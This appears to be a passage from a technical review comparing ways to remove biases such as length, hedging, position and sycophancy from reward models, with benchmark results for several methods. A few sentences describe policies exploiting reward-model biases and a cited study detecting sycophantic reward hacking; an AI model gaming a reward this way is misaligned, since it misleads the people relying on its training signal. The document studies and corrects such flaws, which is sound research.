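Full projection doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by more than half in both Llama-based models, which had been the best calibrated. Fein and colleagues suggest that the directions mostly capture a blanket preference for high confidence in a strongly biased model, but also carry information about how likely the answer is to be right in a well-calibrated one. Halving the component helped AllenAI-Llama-8B but barely changed Skywork-Llama-8B, where the gain of 0.003 was within the 0.009 margin of error.

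A developer therefore can't assume that α = 1 is safe because it worked on another reward model, even one from the same series. Choosing α requires questions with known answers. If the developer tries several values and reports the best result on those same questions, the correction will look slightly better than it is.

### Position

Reward models can also favour an answer because of its place in a list. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. In a second version, they wrote the options in a sentence and compared accuracy when the correct one came first or last. In this version, DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option and the other four models favoured the first.

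The projection worked well for DeBERTa, cutting the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points on GSM8K-MC and from 26.7 to 2.7 on PlausibleQA. The newer models benefited much less. AllenAI-Llama-8B's standard deviation fell from 10.8 to 7.9 on GSM8K-MC but rose from 6.1 to 7.5 on BigBench, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B showed no significant improvement on any dataset. The standard deviation for Skywork-Llama-8B barely changed, going from 7.6 to 7.7 on GSM8K-MC and staying at 5.9 on PlausibleQA.

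The variation across positions A to D fell significantly in nine of the 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. In the sentence version, the gap between first and last position fell significantly in ten combinations and rose significantly in two. One of the increases was from 3.3 to 5.5 points, for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on MMLU. Some of the reductions left most of the bias in place. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap in the sentence version of the mathematics questions fell only from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

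One possible reason is that position does more than add a constant bonus. If a reward model gives every answer labelled A an extra point, removing the direction for A takes that point away. But if the model is worse at recognizing a correct answer in the middle of a list, there is no such bonus to remove.

### Agreement with the user

To test agreement, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is ...") to the question and recorded how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer. On questions the model had ranked correctly without a suggestion, it should still favour the correct answer, whether the suggestion is right or wrong.

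| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds a similar weakness with another method. It sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt that contained a misconception and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on a significant portion of the prompts, and that portion varied with the subject and with how the user applied pressure. This variation is a problem for a single projection because, if agreement shifts the activations in much the same way on every prompt, the projection changes the reward for agreement by a similar amount everywhere, including on prompts where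 the correction already scored higher.

Fein and colleagues derived their direction from pairs in which one response gave the user's suggested answer and the other gave a different one. Projecting out this direction produced inconsistent results. The worst were for AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K-MC, where agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6% and agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Unlike the figures in the table above, the figures for correct suggestions cover questions that the model had answered incorrectly without a suggestion.

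The fall occurred because the projection erased agreement of any kind, whereas the model's fault was agreeing with wrong claims. On questions that the reward model can't answer, the user's suggestion may be the only thing that favours the correct answer. Without any pull towards the user, the model makes its original mistake again. Even perfect erasure of agreement would therefore reduce helpful agreement on these questions.

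Removing a bonus for agreement should not increase harmful agreement. The reward model could answer the questions involved, so without the bonus it should have scored responses by their correctness. The increase in harmful agreement suggests that the projection also damaged the model's ability to recognize correct answers.

A made-up example shows how both changes can happen together. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation is 1 if a response agrees with the user, the second is 1 if it is correct, and the head's weights are (3, 1). When the user is wrong, the agreeing response scores 3 and the correct one scores 1. When the user is right, the agreeing response scores 4 and the wrong one scores 0. Suppose also that one response in every fitting pair is correct and the user is right in three quarters of the pairs. Agreeing responses are then correct more often than disagreeing ones,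 so the difference of means is (1, 0.5). Projecting this direction out changes the head's weights to (0.2, −0.4).

The corrected model prefers the wrong answer in both cases. It still agrees with the user when the user is wrong, scoring agreement 0.2 and the correct answer −0.4. It no longer agrees when the user is right, scoring agreement −0.2 and the wrong answer 0. If the user were right in exactly half of the pairs, the difference of means would be (1, 0), the new weights would be (0, 1), and the model would pick the correct answer in both cases. The published rates don't establish that this happened in AllenAI-Llama-8B, but the example shows that projection can fail because of the choice of pairs, not necessarily because agreement is too complex to erase.

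Research on language models that generate text gives some reason to think that the two kinds of agreement can be separated. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could already answer to compute one direction for agreement with wrong claims and another for agreement with correct ones. In the early layers of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. After the directions for agreement with wrong claims were removed, agreement with correct claims could still be detected in the later layers. Adding one direction mainly changed the corresponding behaviour. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, the base of two of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

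This doesn't carry over directly to a reward head, because the head takes the last layer as input and the two directions partly realigned from layer 30 onward. A developer could make the edit in a middle layer, but the effect would be hard to predict. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured each block's linear contribution to the score in two reward models, then swapped the block's activations between preferred and rejected responses to find its actual effect. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 in an older Skywork model and −0.027 in ArmoRM. A large linear contribution therefore doesn't reliably mean that changing the block will have a large effect on the score.

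Erasing harmful agreement could also achieve only so much, because a response that agrees with a wrong claim is itself wrong, and a reward model should score it lower rather than ignore the difference. Erasure should remove only the bonus for agreement that remains when correctness is held fixed. Balanced pairs would estimate that bonus more directly than a single contrast between agreeing and disagreeing responses.

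### Accuracy and the scale of the reward

Fein and colleagues ran every corrected model on RewardBench 2 to check whether the corrections damaged ordinary judgments. Mean accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, both with the length correction alone and with the corrections for length, position, hedging and stated confidence combined. They tested whether the loss was smaller than five percentage points, and it was in every case. But the top five models in the ranking span five points, so a correction could move the leading model down several places and still pass.

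The measured losses are much smaller than the margin, which is more reassuring than the test result. The largest loss is 2.3 points, for DeBERTa. DeBERTa originally scored 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four responses, so it had little accuracy to lose, and including it makes the average less informative. Without DeBERTa, the combined corrections lower mean accuracy from 81.1% to 80.1%.

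Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but the corrections also changed the gap between the scores. The table shows this gap on RewardBench 2, measured as the average reward of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones.

| Reward model | No correction | Length | Position | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.005 | −0.003 | −0.016 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 2.81 | 2.49 | 2.76 | 2.95 |
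| Skywork-Llama-8B | 20.22 | 19.84 | 11.86 | 5.23 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 10.68 | 10.07 | 6.94 | 7.64 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3.65 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.03 |

In Skywork-Llama-8B, erasing hedging shrank the gap from 20.22 to 5.23, while accuracy barely changed, from 89.4% to 89.3%. The confidence intervals for the average rewards also narrowed, by a factor of about 2.6 for chosen responses and 4.4 for rejected ones, so the scores as a whole moved closer together.

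Removing the hedging direction from Skywork-Llama-8B eliminated about 15 of the original 20 points between chosen and rejected responses. Fein and colleagues interpret the narrower gaps as a sign that the projections removed spurious influences on the reward. That can hardly be the full explanation here, because hedging is unlikely to account for three quarters of the difference between good and bad responses on a benchmark of mathematics, safety and chat. The direction probably overlaps with a more general signal of quality, and what is left of that signal still ranks the responses about as well. The position correction is harder to justify in this model, since it cut the gap by 41% without reducing the variation in accuracy across positions A to D.

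In reinforcement learning, shrinking every reward fourfold acts like making β four times larger. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the rewards of a policy's responses vary too little, the training objective is nearly flat and policy-gradient methods make slow progress, even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. This variance depends on the policy, so the gaps on RewardBench 2 are only a warning sign. Some training methods divide each reward by the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt, which cancels a uniform change of scale. With other methods, a developer should rescale the corrected reward or retune β, since otherwise a policy might look less biased only because it has learned less.

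### Sensitivity to a model's style

Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend on which language model's writing a response resembles. For each of ten models, they calculated how probable a response was under that model, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the response is more typical of that model than of the others. They correlated these values with the rewards of 4,800 responses to real user prompts.

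The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were much larger. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a correlation of 0.37 with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.20 with that of the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The 0.37 correlation corresponds to about 14% of the variance in reward ranks. The results don't show that reward models simply prefer the style of their own base model. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a correlation of −0.05 with the style of Qwen3-0.6B, and Skywork-Qwen-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with that of Qwen3-8B.

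These correlations don't control for response quality. A stronger language model may assign relatively higher probability to good responses, which would produce a positive correlation even if the reward model were unbiased. The opposite signs for the two Qwen2.5 models fit this explanation, but the much stronger Gemma-3-12B-it had correlations near zero or slightly negative with all the Skywork models.

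*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) provides separate evidence that reward models learn which model wrote each response. It studied two human preference datasets and found that reward models memorize this and other dataset-specific shortcuts. On new pairs, they relied too heavily on simple features such as length and compliance. If one model's responses won most of their comparisons in the training data, learning to recognize that model would be an easy way to fit the preferences.

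### Simple and complex biases

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases because removing a direction reduces them. They call agreement and style high-complexity because these seem to be entangled with useful signals. They describe the division as empirical and don't claim that the low-complexity biases are strictly linear inside the network. The division is partly circular, since a bias counts as low-complexity if removing a direction reduces it. Their separate check with INLP supports the division for only some biases and models.

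Whether a bias fits the low-complexity label depends on the reward model and the examples used to define the direction, so a developer can't tell from the name of the bias alone. Hedging fits the label in all five models. Position fits it in DeBERTa, but in Skywork-Llama-8B the correction made no difference in the multiple-choice test. For stated confidence, full projection works in one Skywork model but makes the results worse in another.

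The high-complexity label rests on less evidence. For style, it comes from correlations and the INLP check rather than from a failed correction. For agreement, one type of contrast pair failed, but other research suggests that reward models contain a usable signal. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared 32 genuine responses with 74 that exploited the reward model through sycophancy, all with very high rewards. The two groups' rewards overlapped heavily, but the groups separated clearly along an axis in the model's activations. Detecting an exploit is easier than removing its influence from the reward, so this doesn't prove that a projection would work, but it suggests that complexity alone doesn't explain the failure on agreement.

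A direction's overlap with correctness explains the results better than the concept's complexity does. Removing the bonus for directness helped because the reward models could still judge answers by their content. Removing agreement failed where the user's suggestion was the model's best evidence of which answer was correct, or where the agreement direction included part of what made answers correct.

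Length and sycophancy may not be separate inside a reward model, even though the division puts them in different classes. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which responses that exploited the two biases occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's activations. A detector trained on one bias also detected the other, and optimizing a policy to exploit only one increased both.

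## Comparisons with other ways of correcting a reward model

Developers have to decide which bias to correct before they can project out a direction. The choice is difficult when biases overlap, or when the same reward model overrates length on one set of prompts and agreement on another. BiasReducer addresses this with a set of prepared edits and a rule for choosing among them on each new dataset.

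### A stock of edits to the reward head

Liu and colleagues prepared edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Keeping the reward model fixed, they first trained a small encoder on the differences in activation between preferred and rejected responses in 53,678 pairs. A separate coordinate of the encoder's output detects each attribute. Training ties that coordinate to a measurement of the text, such as word count, and for most attributes also to rewrites made to strengthen or weaken the attribute.

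If c is the covariance of the final activation h with an attribute's detector, the edited reward head is

w(λ) = w − λ · c(w·c)/(c·c).

At λ = 1 the reward no longer covaries with the detector, but the detectors' average correlation with the measured attributes was only 0.55 on held-out data. Unlike LEACE, the edit does not whiten the activations, although more than 100,000 responses would be enough to estimate the covariance matrix of activations with at most 4,096 coordinates.

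Liu and colleagues found that deleting the covariance direction gave an average gain of 6.0 to 15.7 percentage points on three benchmarks, while deleting the direction that the encoder's matching decoder uses to represent the attribute gave only 0.4 to 0.6. This fits the theory of linear guardedness, because deleting any direction other than the covariance direction generally leaves the covariance in place.

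Liu and colleagues choose the strength λ from twelve values between 0.125 and 2, and allow accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs to fall by at most two percentage points. Because the change in reward is proportional to λ, their rule amounts to choosing the largest value within that limit, even if a smaller one would bring the covariance to zero. In one case they used λ = 1.5 for the length edit, which turned the reward for length into a penalty half as large.

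Choosing edits for a new dataset requires responses and their original rewards, but no preference labels. Liu and colleagues compute two numbers for each attribute: the size of the covariance between reward and detector, and the average amount by which the prepared edit would change a reward. They rank the attributes by each number and add the two ranks. BiasReducer-S applies only the top edit. BiasReducer-M goes down the list and combines up to four edits, keeping their combined loss of accuracy within the same budget. BiasReducer-M's selection included the most useful edit in 30 of 35 test cases, while choosing four of the seven attributes at random would include it in about 20.

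Neither number measures whether the reward should depend on an attribute. If the long answers in a new dataset were better because they covered more of the question, length could still rank first. The accuracy budget might not prevent the mistake, because it applies only to the original preference data.

### How much the benchmark gains mean

Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer with two kinds of fine-tuning. One fine-tunes on the rewrites made for the seven attributes. The other adapts RRM, which adds constructed preference pairs to the training data. The original RRM trains a reward model from a language model, but the adapted version continues training a finished reward model, so the results may not reflect what the original can do. The table shows mean accuracy over five reward models.

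| Benchmark | Original | RRM, adapted | Fine-tuning on rewrites | BiasReducer-S | BiasReducer-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

BiasReducer-M has the highest average on every benchmark, but the comparison favours it because Liu and colleagues chose its edits after seeing each benchmark's responses. When they chose one edit per reward model using only the original preference data and applied it to every benchmark, the average gains were 6.6 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 10.1 on Arena-StyleConflict and 1.0 on JudgeBiasBench. Retraining with the adapted RRM gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, so the single edit did better on the first two benchmarks and clearly worse on JudgeBiasBench.

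Another of their experiments comes close to testing plain null-space projection against retraining. With λ fixed at 1 and one attribute chosen per dataset, the gains were 7.7, 12.6 and 4.1 points. The first gain is higher than the 6.2 points for BiasReducer-S with tuned strengths, mainly because one reward model, GRM-8B, gained 22.8 points at λ = 1 but only 9.2 with the tuned value. Full removal probably lowered this model's accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than two points, which would have ruled it out under the budget.

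The largest gains are on Arena-StyleConflict, but they need careful reading because a reward model could score 100% on this benchmark by always preferring the shorter response. Liu and colleagues built it from human votes, keeping 1,000 pairs in which the rejected response was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much formatting. A model that picks at random would score 50%. With BiasReducer-M, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 20.3% to 56.1%, so it went from favouring the longer response in about four out of five pairs to predicting the human choice slightly better than chance. Three of the five models remained below 50%.

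Scores above 50% don't show good judgment either, since a length penalty would also produce them. InternLM2-7B started at 50.7%, so it had no overall preference for the longer response in these pairs. Removing the covariance completely raised its accuracy by 4.3 points, while using the tuned strength raised it by 16.3 points. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from making the reward favor shorter responses, which always helps on this benchmark. A fair test would include the pairs that Liu and colleagues left out, in which people preferred the longer response.

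RM-Bench-Hard has the same limitation, because its correct answers always have a plainer style than the wrong ones. The two-point budget limits the damage on ordinary preference pairs, but those pairs may contain the same biases as the reward model's training data.

### Directions taken from the reward model's mistakes

HARVE, the earlier head edit from some of the same researchers, starts from the reward model's errors instead of from attributes. Liu and colleagues collected pairs of responses of similar length, mostly on law and compliance, in which one response was good and the other had a flaw such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. For each type of flaw, they kept only the pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed response, and averaged the differences in activation to get a direction. They then removed the space spanned by these directions from the reward head.

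When only the mistakes are kept, w·(h(flawed) − h(good)) is positive in every pair, so the average difference must also raise the reward. The average cosine similarity between this difference and the head was −0.05 with all pairs included and 0.24 with only the mistakes. The positive value was guaranteed, and the direction can include any feature that happened to raise the score in those few pairs, although Liu and colleagues see the increase as evidence that mistakes isolate what the model wrongly rewards.

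HARVE raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 21.1 points on average, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning baselines. Accuracy on the other flaws fell in three of eight models, by at most 1.9 points.

Both head-editing papers tested RM-Mistral-7B on RM-Bench-Hard, where its accuracy on chat questions was 16.5% before editing. HARVE raised it to 53.8% and BiasReducer-M to 34.0%. This doesn't establish that HARVE is the better method, because its edit strength, 2.5 for this model, was chosen partly based on RM-Bench results. At that strength, the edit reverses the unwanted component and makes it 1.5 times its original size.

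### Edits inside the network

Formatting can also be removed before it reaches the reward head. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, do this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They used existing autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 features per layer, and proceeded in three steps:

1. A language model wrote 500 answers with Markdown formatting and then removed the markup while keeping the words.
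2. For each feature in the first ten layers, they compared its average activation in the two versions and favoured features whose difference was both large and consistent.
3. When scoring a new response, they set the top ten features to zero and rebuilt the activations from the rest.

Like LEACE, the method uses one vector to measure a feature and another to subtract it. But its encoder is nonlinear, so a feature that isn't active in a text contributes nothing to the subtraction. This makes the edit more selective than a projection, which changes every activation with a component along the chosen direction. Unlike LEACE, the method has no theorem guaranteeing erasure. Information about formatting may survive in other features, and the layers above the edit can rebuild it. Reconstruction error alone changed the reward by an average of 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer.

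RM-Bench can be used to check for overcorrection because it also has an Easy split, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and a Normal split, where the styles match. Across six Llama-based reward models, mean accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.5% on the Hard split but fell by 5.1 points on the Easy split and 1.0 on the Normal split. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three splits, so the fall on the Easy split is not necessarily harmful. The accuracy gap between the Easy and Hard splits shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, about 70% of its original size.

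Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are necessary, because a simpler edit reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. At each target layer, that edit subtracted a fixed vector, the average difference in activations between formatted and plain text, from every response, even those with no formatting. A null-space projection subtracts an amount that depends on the response. Subtracting a fixed vector just before a linear head would change all scores equally, without changing the rankings. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that fixed shifts in earlier layers can be harmful, but it is not evidence against projection at the last layer.

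*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that edits individual neurons. It selects neurons whose activation at the last token correlates with one of five measurable features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It then sets each of these neurons to its median value. Doing so removes single coordinates of the network's hidden layers, whereas a projection can remove a direction that combines many coordinates. If a bias is spread thinly over thousands of neurons, editing only the most strongly correlated ones may leave much of it in place.

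The effects were small. In the reward model GRM-2B, CIRM fixed 1.7% of the neurons, and accuracy on the Hard split rose by 1.9 points. In FsfairX it fixed 0.085%, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off between the Easy and Hard splits, but in FsfairX it did little to reduce length bias. When that model chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, the best was longer than the worst in 63.2% of cases before the edit and 63.4% after.

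A length penalty gave higher overall accuracy on RM-Bench than CIRM with both models (68.9% against 68.6%, and 73.0% against 71.2%). Post-hoc calibration by regressing the reward on length removed almost all of the Easy–Hard gap in GRM-2B but overshot by 20 points in FsfairX.

### Guarantees from training methods

To train causal rewards, Wang and colleagues sort the training responses into bins by a feature such as length, and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss for differences between the bins' reward distributions. They measure these differences with the maximum mean discrepancy, which with a suitable kernel is zero only if the distributions are identical.

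Matching the reward distributions is a stricter condition than zero covariance. In the four-point example, the confounder affects the spread of the rewards but not their average, so LEACE changes nothing, while the penalty would detect the difference. But LEACE removes the covariance exactly on its fitting data, whereas the penalty competes with the preference loss and may leave some dependence. Even perfectly matched distributions would not guarantee counterfactual invariance, which means that changing only the feature leaves the reward unchanged. Wang and colleagues call independence merely a necessary condition for it.

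Like full nonlinear erasure, matching the distributions keeps the reward from favouring long answers that really are better. A second, conditional version of the penalty compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected with rejected. The reward can then stay higher for long answers if raters chose them more often, but this preserves the raters' bias along with any real difference in quality.

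Wang and colleagues tested both versions on data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually marked the preferred answer. With an ordinary reward model, the trained policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses to 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%. The conditional penalty also raised accuracy from 59–79% to 97–99% in classifying restaurant and other business reviews as positive or negative, but lowered it from 70–78% to 55–69% on film reviews.

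A different kind of guarantee concerns the hidden factors that produce a text. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a model can recover all the factors that are independent of a known spurious feature, up to an invertible transformation. A reward trained on these factors alone contains no information about the feature, so even a nonlinear predictor could not recover it. The theorem rests on three conditions:

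- The text is an invertible function of the hidden factors, so the factors can in principle be read back from it.
- The feature takes at least two values, and any event that depends on the spurious factors changes in probability between some of them.
- The fitted model reproduces the joint distribution of texts and feature values exactly.

The first two conditions concern unobserved variables, and the third can only hold approximately with finite data. Linear guardedness doesn't require a theory of how texts arise, and a developer can check it on the fitting data by comparing averages, but it rules out only linear predictors.

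Ng and colleagues define the factors worth keeping as those independent of the spurious feature, so their theorem has the same problem with length as Simai and colleagues' autoencoder.

Their second theorem doesn't require the bias to be identified in advance. It uses several raters whose rewards are linear functions of different subsets of the factors, and recovers the factors that all the raters share. This yields the right factors only if every rater responds to every legitimate factor and no spurious factor influences all the raters. The second condition is doubtful for length. If every rater has some preference for longer answers, the method will treat length as part of quality. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a known feature.

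### Costs and missing comparisons

The table summarizes what each method requires. "CARD" is the practical method that Ng and colleagues built on their first theorem.

| Method | Bias named in advance? | Data and labels | Cost | Side effects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | Yes | About 500 examples per dataset | No training | 0.8 points lower mean accuracy on RewardBench 2; smaller reward gaps |
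| BiasReducer | Seven candidates, then automatic choice | About 67,000 preference pairs, plus rewrites | Trains a small encoder | Up to 2 points lower accuracy on ordinary pairs, by design |
| HARVE | Yes, as types of flaw | Pairs of good and flawed responses | No training | Up to 1.9 points lower accuracy on other flaws |
| SteerRM | Yes | 500 formatted and plain pairs | Needs an existing autoencoder; extra computation for every response | 1.0 point lower accuracy when styles match |
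| CIRM | Yes | 500 preference pairs, plus text measurements | 100 search trials | Small changes in accuracy, in both directions |
| RRM, adapted | No | Preference pairs | Fine-tunes the reward model | No results on ordinary pairs |
| Causal rewards | Yes | Preference pairs with the feature measured | Trains the reward model with a penalty | Accuracy rose on some datasets and fell on others |
| CARD | Yes, as tested | Preference pairs with the feature measured | Trains an autoencoder and a new reward model | No results on general benchmarks |

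When a developer discovers a new bias, the methods that leave the reward model's weights alone or edit only its head take much less work to revise. Projection and the two head edits also add no work at scoring time. However, these methods require someone to anticipate the bias. BiasReducer relaxes this requirement only partly, since it can choose only from its list of seven attributes.

Few of these methods have been compared directly. The BiasReducer paper cites HARVE and the projections of Fein and colleagues but reports no test against either, and none of the papers discussed here tests its method against LEACE. Ng and colleagues compared CARD with causal rewards, using small reward models built on BERT. They trained the models on data with a misleading cue and tested them on sets where the cue was less reliable. On the sycophancy data, the lowest accuracy across the test sets was 63%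 for CARD, 54% for causal rewards and 47% for an ordinary reward model. On product reviews, the figures were 60%, 34% and 31%. Random scoring reached 49% in both cases, so even CARD was only moderately above chance. These results may not carry over to larger reward models.

The five reward models in the BiasReducer study would suit the missing test. A researcher could fit LEACE, a difference-of-means projection and BiasReducer's edit for the same measured attribute, and set their strengths so that each lowers accuracy on ordinary pairs by the same amount. Comparing them on the Easy and Hard splits of RM-Bench would then show which method comes closest to removing style's effect on the reward, and which merely makes the model score plain answers higher.

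## Effects on the responses a policy produces

A correction that raises benchmark accuracy may not improve the responses that users see. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise, optimized a policy against each, and used the other reward models in turn as stand-ins for true quality. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy is therefore informative but does not fully predict the outcome. Few studies of erasure have tested the effect on responses directly by using a corrected reward to select responses or train a policy.

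### Sycophancy and a probe penalty

Papadatos and Freedman ran an early test of this kind in 2024, with the probe penalty R − λS, which has the same form as LEACE's corrected reward. They used the 13-billion-parameter reward model UltraRM to select among responses from the language model OpenChat-3.5. The resulting policy gave feedback on 300 poems. It received each poem once without any opinion from the user, once with a note that the user liked it, and once with a note that the user disliked it. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the feedback given with each note was more positive than the feedback given without an opinion. The positivity gap is the percentage of cases where it was more positive with the "liked" note, minus the percentage with the "disliked" note. The gap is about zero for a policy whose feedback is unaffected by the user's opinion and 100 points for one whose feedback always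 matches it.

A penalty that only made all feedback harsher would affect all three versions and wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap, so this measure is more convincing than a count of compliments.

As N increased up to 32, the gap widened with the original reward and narrowed with the penalized one. A reward that was neutral towards sycophancy should have kept the gap roughly the same as for a single response, so the penalty, at three quarters of the reward's spread, did more than erasure aims to do. The experiment shows that a linear probe inside a reward model can steer selection, but not what a neutral correction would achieve. It also measured only the tone of the feedback, and feedback that ignores the user's opinion can still give bad advice about a poem.

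### Best-of-64 after projecting out length

Fein and colleagues tested their length projection with best-of-64 on the same five reward models as before. The policy was a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and the prompts were open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval and grade-school mathematics problems. For each test they fitted new directions on this policy's responses to other prompts from the same source. The results therefore show how well a correction carries over to new prompts, but not how well it carries over to a new kind of task or another policy.

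The main measure is the within-prompt correlation between reward and length, calculated over the 64 responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. As a rule of thumb, if rewards and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the highest-reward response is longer than the average response to that prompt by about 2.3 times the correlation, measured in standard deviations of length for that prompt. A correlation of 0.10 makes it about a quarter of a standard deviation longer.

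The table shows the AlpacaEval results. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the response chosen by the corrected reward model over the one chosen by the original, after a statistical adjustment for length. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | 46.2% |
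| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | 51.8% |

The mean absolute correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The projection removed nearly all of it in DeBERTa, but between 47% and 65% remained in the three Skywork models. These figures may understate the dependence on length, because they average over prompts. A reward that favoured long answers on half the prompts and short ones on the other half could have an average correlation of zero.

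Four of the five win rates are significantly above 50%, though only DeBERTa's is more than two points above it. AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices became significantly worse. It had already slightly favoured shorter answers, so it had no length bonus to remove. Erasing a length direction fitted on mathematics also lowered its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.9 points, the largest loss among the newer models, which suggests that length and quality overlap more in its activations.

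In mathematics, where solutions were graded with an answer key instead of a judge, Fein and colleagues fitted the directions on 512 questions and tested them on 807 others. Across five models, the mean absolute correlation with length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of selected solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by −0.2, 0.2, 0 and −0.1 points, or at most about two questions each. They had little room to improve, because none of their correlations with length had exceeded 0.03 in absolute value.

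Even DeBERTa's improvement may have little to do with length itself. Fein and colleagues also tried a correction that uses only the length and reward of each response. It lowered DeBERTa's correlation almost as far as the projection did, from 0.297 to 0.015, but accuracy slipped to 32.3%. The projection also removes other differences between long and short solutions that lie along the same direction, such as repetition, and that may be what helped.

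### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the other correction. It assumes that a reward is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length, and that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. The method fits a smooth curve to reward against length for all the responses, then subtracts it from the rewards. Subtracting a straight line instead would be the same as applying the oracle version of LEACE and leaving the reward head unchanged. A curve can also remove a preference for medium-length answers. The method needs no access to activations, and calibrating 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor.

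The curve is fitted to responses from all prompts together, which can cause problems when the calibrated reward is used to choose among responses to one prompt. Suppose prompt A has answers of 100 and 200 words, and prompt B has answers of 300 and 400 words. The reward model scores both answers to A at 1 and both answers to B at 3.

| Prompt | Words | Original reward | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
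| A | 100 | 1 | 2.2 |
| A | 200 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | 300 | 3 | 2.6 |
| B | 400 | 3 | 1.8 |

The pooled correlation between reward and length is 0.89, although length doesn't affect reward within either prompt. The best-fitting line rises by 0.8 points per 100 words, and subtracting it brings the pooled correlation to zero. But this calibration creates a bias toward shorter answers that the reward model didn't have. The shorter answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 points more than the longer one, so best-of-N always picks the shorter one.

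The two-point difference between the prompts may be arbitrary. Preference data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so another reward model with the same preferences could score the answers to A at 3 and the answers to B at 1. The fitted line would then slope downwards, and the calibration would favour longer answers.

The best-of-64 tests showed a similar pattern. On AlpacaEval, the calibration cut the mean absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the mean absolute within-prompt correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. After calibration, the within-prompt correlation was negative for all four newer reward models. It was already negative for AllenAI-Llama-8B and changed sign for the other three. Its absolute value increased in three of the four. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B changed most, from 0.088 to −0.228, enough to make the winning response about half a standard deviation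 shorter than average. The calibration's average win rate was 49.7%, compared with 51.1% for the projection.

In mathematics, by contrast, all five reward models favoured longer solutions to the same question after calibration. For the four newer models, the correlation between length and reward rose to between 0.074 and 0.146. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A likely reason for the length bias is that harder questions lead to longer solutions with lower rewards. The fitted curve then slopes downwards, and subtracting it raises the rewards of longer solutions relative to shorter ones.

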